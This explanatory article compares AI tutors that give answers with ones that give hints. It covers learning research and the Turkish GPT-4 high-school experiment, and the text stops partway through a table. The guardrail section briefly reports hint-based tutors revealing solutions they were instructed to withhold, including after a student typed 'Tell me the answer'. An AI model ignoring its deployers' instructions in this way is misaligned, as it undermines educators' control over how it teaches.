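# AI tutors that give answers and AI tutors that give hints: user approval and later test scores

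## What the two kinds of tutor are and how they are compared

An AI tutor is a chatbot that people use to learn a subject or get through exercises in it. When a learner asks for the solution, some tutors give it, while others offer hints or questions instead. Researchers compare these designs by how much users approve of the tutor and how well they later do on a test without AI. One design can get higher approval while the other leads to higher test scores, and it is an open question whether the designs users prefer also leave them better able to work alone.

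An answer-giving tutor is a chatbot that supplies the full solution when asked, while a hint-based tutor is one that its makers have instructed or trained to hold back the final answer. For example, a problem in an eleventh-grade mathematics class might ask for the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student who has not started on it types "What is the answer?", the answer-giving tutor replies that the given line has slope 2/3, that parallel lines share a slope, and that the equation is therefore y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The student can copy down the equation and move on. The hint-based tutor replies with something like "What do you know about the slopes of parallel lines?", which leaves the student with all the algebra still to do.

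*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a Turkish high school that compared an answer-giving tutor with a hint-based one. Students sent the answer-giving tutor the message "What is the answer?" more often than any other. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed only in their prompts, which the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints side by side. The same model can therefore serve as either kind of tutor. General assistants in their ordinary settings are mostly answer-giving tutors. Hint-based tutors include school products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, and also the study modes in some general assistants, such as ChatGPT. A study mode makes the assistant teach step by step, and the user can usually switch it off.

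### The range between answers and questions

Many kinds of reply lie between a complete solution and a bare question. For the parallel-line problem they might look like this:

| What the tutor supplies | A reply to "What is the answer?" |
| --- | --- |
| Full solution | "2x − 3y + 13 = 0", with or without the reasoning |
| Worked steps | The whole method on a similar line, or every step of this one except the last |
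| Graded hints | "Parallel lines have the same slope." If the student is still stuck: "Put the given line in the form y = mx + b." Then: "The slope is 2/3." |
| Questions only | "What do two parallel lines have in common?" |
| Answer after an attempt | "Show me your try first." The solution follows once the student has sent one |

Researchers divide this range differently. The programming tutor in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) has eight levels of help, from encouragement with no new content to a complete program, and its software sets a maximum level for each reply. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels: minimal, prompting, hinting, explaining and solving. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana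 and Liew, 2026) uses prompts for three modes, including a "solver" prompt that asks for the full solution with no explanation of how to reach it. A Socratic tutor is a hint-based tutor that works mainly by asking questions.

A tutor described as giving hints may also give answers, so it is safer to check what it showed students than to rely on the label. Tutoring software from before language models often gave hints in sequence, ending in what Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, call a bottom-out hint, which gives the exact answer or final step to a student who is entirely stuck. They also describe hint abuse, where students request one hint after another without engaging with the material, and help avoidance, where students who need a hint do not ask for it. Papers also differ in what they call a hint. The programming tool in *Exploring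 How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) has bottom-out hints that contain only part of the solution. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, the "hints" were worked solutions, so that tutor gave answers.

Some tutors encourage students to attempt a problem before getting help, while others require it. Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, instructed his course's tutor to give away one step at a time and to encourage students to try the problem before it revealed the answer, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. A homework tool at Carnegie Mellon University requires students to submit a written proof before it returns any comments. It is one of two tools that Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied in *Supporting or Replacing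 Students' Reasoning?*.

The replies students receive can differ a good deal from what the prompt asks for. Lee and colleagues classified 14,637 replies from an assistant in a US university course on AI. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. About 55% of the replies solved the student's task outright, another 40% explained an approach, and just over 2% gave hints or prompts. The true share of full solutions is probably higher, because in a check of 300 replies the automatic classifier mistook solutions for explanations 57 times and explanations for solutions only 9 times. The data come from one course and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, but they give some idea of how a general assistant replies without instructions on how to teach.

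A guardrail is an instruction or feature meant to stop a tutor from revealing the full solution, but tutors sometimes reveal it anyway. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of cybersecurity students whose tutor had a Socratic prompt, reports that the tutor's last reply contained a solution in 14.5% of 379 conversations. The second Carnegie Mellon tool was a chatbot instructed not to give final answers or complete proof steps. Chen and colleagues show it giving a student the next substitution after the message "I don't know, tell me", and then the factorisation after "Tell me the answer". Human supervisors can also override a guardrail. In a UK classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors supervised the AI's messages, and one recalled overriding its questions because students grew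 frustrated and lost interest.

If some students in the hint group get the tutor to give them answers anyway, the two groups will be tutored more similarly than the designs intend, and the experiment will tend to underestimate any difference the designs make.

### The withdrawal design

Researchers usually use a withdrawal design to measure how much people learn from a tutor. They assign people, preferably at random, to comparison groups, called arms. One arm might get an answer-giving tutor, another a hint-based tutor, and another only the textbook. Everyone then works through exercises with whatever help their arm provides; for those with a tutor, this phase is called assisted practice. Afterwards the researchers remove the AI and give all arms the same unassisted test to measure learning.

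The conclusions depend on which groups a study compares. An experiment with only the two tutors can show that hints beat answers, but not that either beats working alone. What the control group does also matters. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people before and after an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, using questions in the style of the GRE, the American admissions exam for graduate school. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of the tutor from the benefit of doing practice problems for an hour, because the untutored group watched unrelated videos.

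Scores from assisted practice measure the student and the tutor together, so they can't replace an unassisted test. A student who copies out 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 earns full marks for the exercise but may still be unable to find a slope. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 153 students in an ordinary course to get the two Carnegie Mellon tools earlier or later in the term. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, but the groups did not differ significantly on the next exam, which students took without AI. The tools may still have taught students something, since a sample of that size could miss a modest effect in either direction, but the homework gain was poor evidence of learning.

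The psychology review *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour, and performance as the temporary fluctuations measured during practice or just after it. It cites many experiments in which the two moved in opposite directions, and the conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most learning. Scores during practice therefore don't show whether students learn more from a tutor that gives hints or one that gives answers.

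The timing of the test can also change the result. In one experiment from the same review, students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tested themselves. After two days and after a week, the students who tested themselves recalled more. Many AI studies test people within the hour, and Northcutt and colleagues list the lack of a later test as a limitation of their work.

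Students must also actually take the later test without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares results on mathematics questions that AI can easily solve with results on questions that it cannot, before and after the release of ChatGPT. On supervised tests of retention, students did progressively worse on the AI-solvable questions relative to the others. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the AI-solvable questions rose by a cumulative 85% relative to the others, probably because students were using AI during the tests. A take-home quiz is therefore weak evidence of how much students learned from a tutor.

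### Four forms of user approval

User approval means any sign that users like a tutor, and studies measure it in four main ways. Users can rate a single reply, with a thumbs-up or by picking the better of two replies. They can rate a whole session, usually in a questionnaire at the end. When two tutors are available, researchers can observe which one users choose. Researchers can also use logs to see whether users come back and how much they use the tutor when they do.

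One student could easily give four different verdicts on the tutor that gives hints. At eleven at night, with the parallel-line problem due in the morning, she gives a thumbs-down to its question about slopes. Twenty minutes later, she has solved the problem herself and rates the session highly. The next evening, with both tutors open, she picks the one that gives answers because she has football practice. In the week before the exam, she goes back to the one that gives hints.

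The forms of approval disagree because people give them at different moments and with different things at stake. Someone rating a single reply compares it with what they wanted at that moment, which may have been just the answer. A session rating reflects the effort but also any sense of progress. Whether students choose a tutor depends heavily on the alternative. They may put up with a strict tutor when the only other resource is a textbook, but abandon it when an ordinary chatbot is easily available. Pisan built his tutor around that concern, so it favors revising a reply over refusing help. He reasoned that students who meet too many refusals will go back to chatbots without guardrails.

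Continued use is perhaps the hardest measure to interpret. Bastani and colleagues found that students in the Turkish experiment sent more messages to the hint-based tutor than to the answer-giving one and spent 13% more time with it. The students may have been more interested, or the hints may just have taken longer to get through. Heavy use can also be a sign of difficulty. Once all the students in Chen and colleagues' study had access to the chatbot, those with less confidence in their own ability used it more.

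Users can show any of these signs without having seen a test result, and their impression of having learned is a doubtful substitute for one. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study of British postal workers learning to type postcodes. Workers who spread out their practice retained the skill better than those who crammed, but they were less satisfied with their training because they felt, correctly, that they were falling behind during it.

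Expert opinion doesn't reliably show how much students learn from an AI tutor either. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 experienced tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems from different AI models. Some models that the tutors ranked low still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutoring.

### Effect sizes in standard deviations

Tests in different studies are scored on different scales, so researchers often convert differences in scores into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which is how far scores typically fall from the average. The effect size is the average score in one group minus the average in another, divided by the SD.

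On the unassisted exam in the Turkish experiment, students who had practised without AI (the control group) averaged 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.277. Those who had practised with the answer-giving tutor scored 0.054 lower, after adjustment for earlier grades and other factors. Dividing 0.054 by 0.277 gives an effect of about −0.19 SD. The gap is about five points out of a hundred, or 17% of the control group's average, the figure in the paper's abstract. If the scores followed a bell curve, a student in the middle of the class would fall to about the 42nd percentile.

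A loss of 0.19 SD is small by the traditional standard but close to large by a newer one based on education trials. The psychologist Jacob Cohen set the traditional standard, calling 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020) objects that Cohen drew these thresholds from a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, and proposes new ones from almost 750 randomised trials in education. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD, according to the Center for Global Development's summary. Kraft counts effects under 0.05 SD as small and those over 0.20 as large. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36% of the effects examined were below 0.05 SD.

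The effects in the Turkish study should be discounted somewhat, however, because the exam mirrored the practice problems and followed them in the same 90-minute session. Kraft (2020) notes that tests that researchers design around the material they taught often show effects two to four times as large as broad standardised tests do, and that effects also look larger right after an intervention than months later.

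SD units also matter when a study reports that two tutors are equal. Northcutt and colleagues set their margin for "equivalent" at 0.25 SD of the gain in score, or 4.09 percentage points. A margin that wide could in principle include an effect that Kraft would call large, although the comparison is rough because gains and scores have different spreads. In this study, AI tutoring came out 0.58 points behind human tutoring, and the 90% confidence interval, from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 points ahead, was well within the margin.

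## Why withholding an answer might help or hurt learning

Research on learning gives reasons to expect that students could learn more from either kind of tutor. Experiments on memory and problem-solving favour hints, because they suggest that people retain more of what they have to recall or work out for themselves. But beginners may do better with a tutor that gives answers, since experiments on worked solutions suggest that they learn faster when someone shows them what to do. Most of this research predates AI chatbots, so it doesn't test the two tutors directly.

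### Retrieval practice and desirable difficulties

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) reports two experiments, the first of which is the passage-reading experiment mentioned earlier. In the second, 180 undergraduates spent four periods on a short passage about the sun or sea otters. Some only read it, while others spent one or three of the periods writing down all they could remember, without feedback. The students then predicted how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test after five minutes, and the rest took it after a week.

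| How students spent the four periods | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week | Own forecast, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading four times | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Reading three times, recalling once | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Reading once, recalling three times | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Students who studied only by reading read the whole passage about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it 3.4 times. The students who only read were the most confident but remembered the least a week later. One explanation, given in WashU's *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, is that a recall test makes students practise the skill they will need later.

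In the parallel-line problem, a tutor that asks "What do you know about the slopes of parallel lines?" makes the student recall a fact that the full solution would have stated. But a single recall attempt produced most of the benefit in the experiment, and the difference between 56% and 61% was not statistically significant. A student who reads a full solution, closes the chat and redoes the problem from memory might therefore get much of the benefit of a hint.

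Retrieval also requires that the student has already learned the material. The undergraduates had just read the passage and recalled at least 70% of it on their practice tests. A student who never learned that parallel lines have the same slope gets little from a question about it.

Retrieval practice is one of what Bjork calls desirable difficulties, the conditions described earlier that can hurt performance in practice but improve learning. Another is mixing different types of problem. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007), college students practised finding the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, against 60% for those who had the four types mixed together. On a test a week later, the first group scored 20% and the mixed group 63%. Mixed practice forces students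 to work out which formula a problem needs, and a tutor that names the method straight away does that part for them. Bjork adds that a difficulty is desirable only if learners can overcome it.

### Productive failure

In productive failure, students begin with a problem they don't yet know how to solve. Afterward, a teacher compares their attempts and explains the standard solution. Kapur and Roll argue in *Productive Failure* (2023) that the attempt brings out what students already know and where it falls short, so they can see what each part of the solution is for when the teacher explains it.

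*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) compared two ninth-grade classes, totaling 74 students, at a boys' school in Singapore. The same teacher taught both classes standard deviation over four periods. In one class, groups of three spent the first two periods inventing ways to measure which of three footballers scored most consistently. Each group produced about seven ideas, but none arrived at the standard deviation, which the teacher taught in the remaining two periods. The other class learned the formula from the start, solved more practice problems and also had homework.

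The two classes could calculate a standard deviation equally well afterwards, scoring 8.70 and 8.69 out of 10. On questions that required them to evaluate flawed measures of consistency, the class that had tried first averaged 6.12 and the other class averaged 3.01, a gap of roughly 1.4 standard deviations.

The experiment is weak evidence that the gap would be as large elsewhere, because it had only one class per method and can't separate the effect of the method from other differences between the classes. The gap also depends on how good the direct teaching is. When a teacher in another pair of classes explained ten critical features of the formula, such as why the deviations must be positive, the advantage of trying first was smaller, at 0.89 points.

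A meta-analysis by Kapur and Tanmay Sinha covered 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who tried problems first did 0.36 SD better than those taught first on conceptual understanding and transfer (using an idea on a new kind of problem), but no better on procedures. The results favoured teaching first for children in second to fifth grade, perhaps because they have fewer ideas and strategies to try. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to have students try first only for three to five big ideas a semester.

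Studies of productive failure support hint-based tutors less than they may seem to, because in productive failure students try a problem without hints and then get a full explanation. *Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a study of 109 seventh-graders in which one class received question prompts and hints while trying. That class did worse than the class that tried without help, and only marginally better than the class that was taught first. In a similar study by Loibl and Rummel, guidance improved the solutions students came up with but not their test scores.

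A tutor that requires an attempt and then gives the complete solution is therefore the closest design to productive failure. A Socratic tutor that never gives the solution leaves out the part of the method where students learn the right answer, unless a teacher supplies it later.

### Worked examples and cognitive load

The main argument for showing solutions comes from psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few new items in working memory at once. A beginner searching for a solution must track the goal, the current state of the problem and the possible next moves, which leaves little capacity for noticing the general method. A worked example, meaning a problem with its solution written out step by step, removes the need to search. Beginners who study worked examples often learn more than beginners who solve the same problems unaided, a finding called the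 worked-example effect.

In algebra experiments by Sweller and Cooper (1985), some students alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem, while others solved every problem themselves. The students with examples spent much less time on practice and then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems with a different structure. Students could use the time saved to study more examples.

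A student who is new to slopes may struggle with the tutor's question about parallel lines. She has to recall what a slope is, realise that she must rearrange 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 to find it, and keep in mind that the new line also passes through a given point. The full solution sets these steps out in order.

Sweller questioned the benefit of leaving learners to search for a solution when the search is slow and may fail. Kapur replies that the experiments behind this view mostly compared direct teaching with discovery under little or no guidance, which are not the only options. He cites a 1957 experiment by Kittel on word puzzles, in which some students had to find the rule alone, some received a hint and some were told the rule first. Those who received a hint did best on retention and transfer. Kapur also argues that students can bring informal knowledge to a new topic, which eases the load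 on working memory. So whether a problem overloads a student depends on what she already knows, as cognitive load theory itself implies.

A chatbot's answer may not help students learn even where worked examples do. Students in the worked-example experiments usually studied the solution to one problem and then solved another themselves. A student who wants to finish her homework may copy the chatbot's solution without studying it or solving another problem. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) cite a study by Wood and Middleton of people teaching young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most when the tutors gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and asking the child to repeat it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

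Dialogue isn't always better than explanation, though. In their experiments on physics tutoring, VanLehn and colleagues found that dialogue with a tutor reliably beat reading a text with the same content only when beginners studied material written for more advanced students.

The benefit of worked examples also shrinks as learners improve and can become a disadvantage, a pattern called expertise reversal. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001), in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, followed trade apprentices learning to write programs for relay circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but with more training the apprentices learned more from solving problems. The usual explanation is that learners who already know the steps spend effort reading them and matching them to what they know, and get no practice.

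### The assistance dilemma and clicking through hints

Koedinger and Aleven (2007) use the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of when to give help and when to withhold it. Learners who get too much help may not think the problem through themselves, while those who get too little may get stuck or practise mistakes. Expertise reversal suggests a partial answer, which is to show beginners full solutions and withdraw the help as they improve. But nobody has a formula for how much help a given student needs at a given step.

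The evidence for adjusting help to prior knowledge is also less consistent than the theory suggests. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014) compared materials ranging from worked examples, through examples with errors for students to find and fix, to ordinary problems. Worked examples saved time and mental effort, but which materials helped most did not depend on learners' prior knowledge. The classic experiments compared worked examples with solving problems unaided, which is harder than solving them with a good hint-based tutor. When the alternative is a problem with hints and feedback from tutoring software, worked examples tend to show a smaller advantage, and often save time without raising test scores.

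Even well-judged hints can fail if students don't read them. Much of the evidence comes from the Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University that check each step of a solution and offer hints on request. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues point out in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that such software tracks behaviour in enough detail to study how students use help. In the geometry version, Aleven and Koedinger found that students who asked for a hint usually kept clicking until they reached the bottom-out hint, and often spent too little time on the earlier hints to have read them.

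Ryan Baker and colleagues studied "gaming the system", a wider set of habits that includes clicking through hints and systematically guessing until an answer is right. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), they observed middle-school students and found that gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than other off-task behaviour, such as chatting. Students who gamed often scored substantially lower on the later test than students who never did, even after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge. This is a correlation, and some of those students may have gamed because they were lost or disliked the subject.

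Students can still learn from the last hint, which gives the answer. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) found that students who spent longer thinking after seeing it tended to learn more, which suggests that they were using it as a worked example. Students who click through the same hints can therefore learn different amounts, depending on what they do after they see the answer.

Software designers tried to discourage students from clicking through the hints. By 2005 the Cognitive Tutors made students wait before the final hint appeared. Designers believed the delay would improve learning, but this was largely untested at the time. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) instead gave students feedback on how they asked for help. The students used hints better afterwards, but they did not learn more geometry. Chatbots raise the same problem, since a student can type "just tell me" instead of pressing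 a button.

### Why effort can feel like failure

If hints make practice harder, students may take the difficulty as a sign that they are learning little. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019). One of them, Greg Kestin, later instructed the physics tutor described above.

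The experiment took two class meetings in the twelfth week of each course. The researchers randomly divided the students between two rooms, each with its own instructor. For the class on static equilibrium, one room had a lecture and the other had active learning. In active learning, students tried the problems in small groups while the instructor went around asking questions and helping. The rooms swapped methods for the next class, on fluids, so every student experienced both. Both methods used the same slides and handouts. After trying each problem, the active groups received the same full solution as the lecture groups.

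At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. The test's author had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 SD higher than those in the lectures but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower.

The researchers attribute much of this to fluency, or how smoothly an explanation flows. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for that rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration and confusion. A smooth lecture gives students few chances to discover that they can't solve the problem. Among students who knew more physics beforehand,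 the sense of learning matched scores more closely, so the beginners who most need to judge their own progress may be the worst at it.

The parallel with AI tutors is fairly close, since a chatbot's full solution is about as fluent as an explanation can be. But the active classes gave students the answer after every attempt, and they included group work and an instructor's help. The test came immediately after class, so the experiment didn't measure whether the advantage lasted.

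Effort doesn't always make students unhappy either. In the Singapore experiment, the class that tried and failed to invent the standard deviation reported about the same engagement as the class that learned the formula first, 3.84 against 3.82 out of 5. Explaining the purpose of the effort may also help. Deslauriers and colleagues had an instructor explain it in a 20-minute talk near the start of another course. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said they had come to see active learning as more effective. The study had no comparison group without the talk, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

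### What the theories predict for AI tutors

The theories conflict less once the learner's knowledge, the way she uses the help and the type of test are specified.

| Learner and stage | Unassisted test | Design that should do better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beginner learning a procedure, who studies the solution and then tries a similar problem | Similar problems, soon afterwards | Answer-giving tutor |
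| An older student meeting a new concept, with enough knowledge to attempt the problem | Questions about why the method works, or a new kind of problem | Tutor that gives the full solution after an attempt |
| A student practising something she has already been taught | Any test, but especially one days or weeks later | Hint-based tutor |
| A student who copies solutions when she can get them | Any test | Hint-based tutor, if its guardrail holds |
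| A student who clicks or argues her way through the hints to the answer | Any test | Little difference |

If the passage-reading results also apply to AI tutoring, an experiment that tests students within an hour of the lesson should tend to understate the advantage of hints. Averaging scores across a class of mixed ability could also hide opposite effects, if beginners learn more from solutions and stronger students learn more from hints.

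The theories' predictions differ most clearly when students with an answer-giving tutor are compared with students who practise without AI. If the solutions serve as worked examples, beginners with the tutor should score higher on later tests than beginners who struggle alone. If students copy the solutions and miss the practice they would otherwise have had, they should score lower than students with no tutor.

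The Harvard results suggest that students will rate a hint-based session lower straight afterwards, even when they have learned more from it. This gap between ratings and learning should be widest among beginners and should narrow once students see a test score. Not all studies of AI tutors that measured perceived learning find this pattern.

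## The Turkish high-school experiment

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues compared students who practised with an answer-giving tutor, with a hint-based tutor, or from a textbook without AI. The theories' predictions differ most on how the answer-giving tutor compares with practice without AI. During practice, both AI groups outscored the textbook group, and the hint-based group did best by a wide margin. On the exam straight afterwards, the hint-based group scored about the same as the textbook group. The answer-giving group scored lower, though a later reanalysis found that this difference could be due to chance. Students also seem to have liked the hint-based tutor more than the answer-giving one.

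### How the sessions worked

The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-grade classes. The main results cover 839 students, excluding the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and students who skipped the opening survey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the term, which together covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum.

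At the start of a session, the teacher went over a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked on four or five practice problems. After that, they closed their books and laptops and took an exam in which each problem resembled one they had just practised. In the session with the parallel-line problem, for instance, the first exam problem was to find the line through (1, −2) that is perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Having copied down the practice answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, was no help here, but students who had understood the practice problems could find the slope of the given line, work out the perpendicular slope and arrive at y = −2x.

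Only the practice period differed between the groups. Students in the control group had their textbook and notes but no devices. In the other two groups, each student had a laptop that opened to one of the tutors, while a teacher and a staff member watched to make sure nobody used other websites. Practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades, which gave students a reason to take the exam seriously but also to copy answers during practice.

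The researchers assigned each class to one of three arms for all four sessions. Since the school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, the three groups should have been alike at the start. The researchers had only 52 laptops, enough for two classes at a time, so instead of a simple lottery they used an optimisation program to fit the sessions around the timetable while keeping the arms balanced.

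The experiment had a few problems, but they probably didn't affect the results. In three sessions in the main sample, a class in the answer-giving arm practised without the AI tutor, once because the laptops arrived late. The researchers kept those students in the answer-giving arm to preserve the random assignment, and leaving them out barely changed the results. On average, about 12% of students were absent, at similar rates in all three arms. Master's and doctoral students from two Turkish universities marked the papers blind, so a teacher's opinion of a student could not affect the score.

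### The two prompts

The researchers called the answer-giving tutor GPT Base and the hint-based tutor GPT Tutor. They gave GPT Base a four-sentence prompt with instructions to help the student through the process of solving the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully, followed by the problem itself. GPT-4 usually gave priority to the student's instructions, so a student who asked for the answer typically got it.

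GPT Tutor's prompt runs to about a page:

| Part of the prompt | Answer-giving tutor (GPT Base) | Hint-based tutor (GPT Tutor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the problem | Included | Included |
| Requests for the answer | Follow the student's instructions | Never give the full solution |
| Before any help | No condition | Ask the student to show work so far |
| Amount of help | No limit | As little as possible at first, then more |
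| Correct solution | Not included | Included |
| Likely mistakes and how to respond | Not included | Included |

The hint-based tutor could still give a lot of help. Its hints could include the next step of the solution, and it was supposed to tell students whether their proposed answers were right. For the parallel-line problem, the prompt contains a four-step solution and a mistake students may make, giving the slope of the original line as 2. If a student does this, GPT-4 should point out that the equation is not yet in the form that shows the slope. Teachers at the school supplied the solutions and the likely mistakes.

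The prompt was fairly rough by later standards. The printed version describes the student to GPT-4 as learning about conditional propositions, apparently a leftover from a logic lesson, and then sets a geometry problem. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*).

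### Practice scores and exam scores

The table gives the control group's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far each tutor group's score was above or below it. The differences allow for students' earlier grades, year and teacher, as well as the session and the grader.

| | Control average | Answer-giving tutor | Hint-based tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, with the tutor | 0.284 | +0.137 (+48%) | +0.361 (+127%) |
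| Exam, without it | 0.321 | −0.054 (−17%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

Each percentage is a share of the control average in the same row, and the percentages look large partly because those averages are low. Students with only a textbook scored 28 out of 100 in practice, on problem sets that included questions from university entrance exams. The practice gains were about 0.48 standard deviations for the answer-giving tutor and 1.26 for the hint-based one, both much larger than the exam loss of 0.19 calculated earlier.

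Adding the differences to the control averages gives rough scores for each tutor group with and without the tutor. The hint-based group fell from about 65 points in practice to 32 on the exam, and the answer-giving group fell from 42 to 27. The control group rose from 28 to 32, so a much harder exam can't explain the falls. Even with hints, most of what students achieved in practice depended on having the tutor.

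These figures come from the 2024 working paper. The version Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 repeats the 48%, 127% and 17% in its abstract. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reran the main analysis on the released data, and their results match all four differences.

### How certain the exam loss is

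The same reanalysis found that the exam loss is much less certain than the practice gains. Students in one class share a teacher and a lesson, so their scores tend to be correlated, and 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The main analysis uses 2,848 student results from individual sessions, but these come from only 44 classes: 17 in the control group, 13 with the answer-giving tutor and 14 with the hint-based one.

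Bastani and colleagues allowed for this grouping, but their method can make results look too certain when there are few classes. Also, six of the 13 answer-giving classes had teachers with no class in another arm, so those classes can't be compared with classes in other arms under the same teacher.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied two statistical corrections for studies with few classes. The practice gains remained clearly significant. For the exam loss, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the tutor made no difference) rose from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.11, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. The hint-based group's 0.050 lead over the answer-giving group on the exam was also no longer statistically significant. When the analysis did not adjust for teachers, the loss shrank from 0.054 to 0.020.

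The working paper also reports a direct comparison of the group averages, which the researchers had registered before the study. It shows an exam loss of 0.035, or about 11% of the control average. Adding the honours classes to the main analysis makes the loss 0.064, and adding the students who skipped the survey makes it 0.069.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not show that the answer-giving tutor harmed later performance. That seems right if showing harm requires ruling out chance. But all of these estimates are negative, so some harm is still more likely than none. Its size is very uncertain, and the 17% is better read as one of several estimates than as a measurement of the harm from using ChatGPT.

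The result for the hint-based tutor is more precise. The corrected interval runs from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.033, so the data are hard to reconcile with an exam gain above about three points out of 100, even though the group's practice scores rose by 36 points. Most of the practice gain therefore did not carry over to the exam. The hints may still have helped students learn more, since a gain of 0.033 would be about 0.12 SD, slightly above the median in the education trials that Kraft reviewed.

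### Wrong answers or copied answers

The answer-giving tutor could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them copy answers instead of practicing. The first explanation was plausible because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the message "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. The method was wrong in 42% of its replies, and in 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

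The researchers then checked whether students did worse on problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. During practice, they did much worse on these problems. If the wrong methods had also misled students about the mathematics, the answer-giving group should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but there was no reliable sign of this. The estimated loss was 0.029 (standard error 0.040) for a problem on which GPT-4 always used a wrong method, compared with one on which it never did. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out some harm from bad explanations, but they don't look like the main cause.

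The effect of GPT-4's arithmetic errors also suggests that students were copying solutions without checking them. High-school students can usually check a sum, so students who read the solutions closely should have caught more arithmetic errors than errors of method. Yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. GPT-4 made few arithmetic errors, so this comparison is imprecise too.

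The chat logs support the copying explanation more directly. The researchers classified each student's first message about each problem. In the first session, 38% of first messages to the answer-giving tutor repeated the question and another 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, the shares were 26% and 36%, so students were no more inclined to work things out with the tutor than at the start.

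In students' first session with the hint-based tutor, 31% of first messages repeated the question, but by the fourth session only 13% did. By then the most common first message was an attempted answer, at 24%, followed by a request for help solving the problem, at 22%. Students using this tutor were also much more likely to get through a whole session without asking for the answer or pasting in the question.

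The tutor asked for students' work before helping, so they may have learned to send some to get a response, rather than learned better study habits from the hints. An "attempted answer" could also be a guess, because the tutor would say whether it was right. Some of the ninth-grade logic problems ask only whether a statement is true or false, and a student can find the answer to one of these in two messages by guessing. This may partly explain why the group did so well in practice but no better than the control group on the exam.

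### What students thought of the tutors

After each exam, students answered five questions about the session. Graders had not yet marked the papers, so students could rely only on their own impressions. The table leaves out a question about how long the exam took.

| Question | Answer-giving tutor, against control | Hint-based tutor, against control |
| --- | --- | --- |
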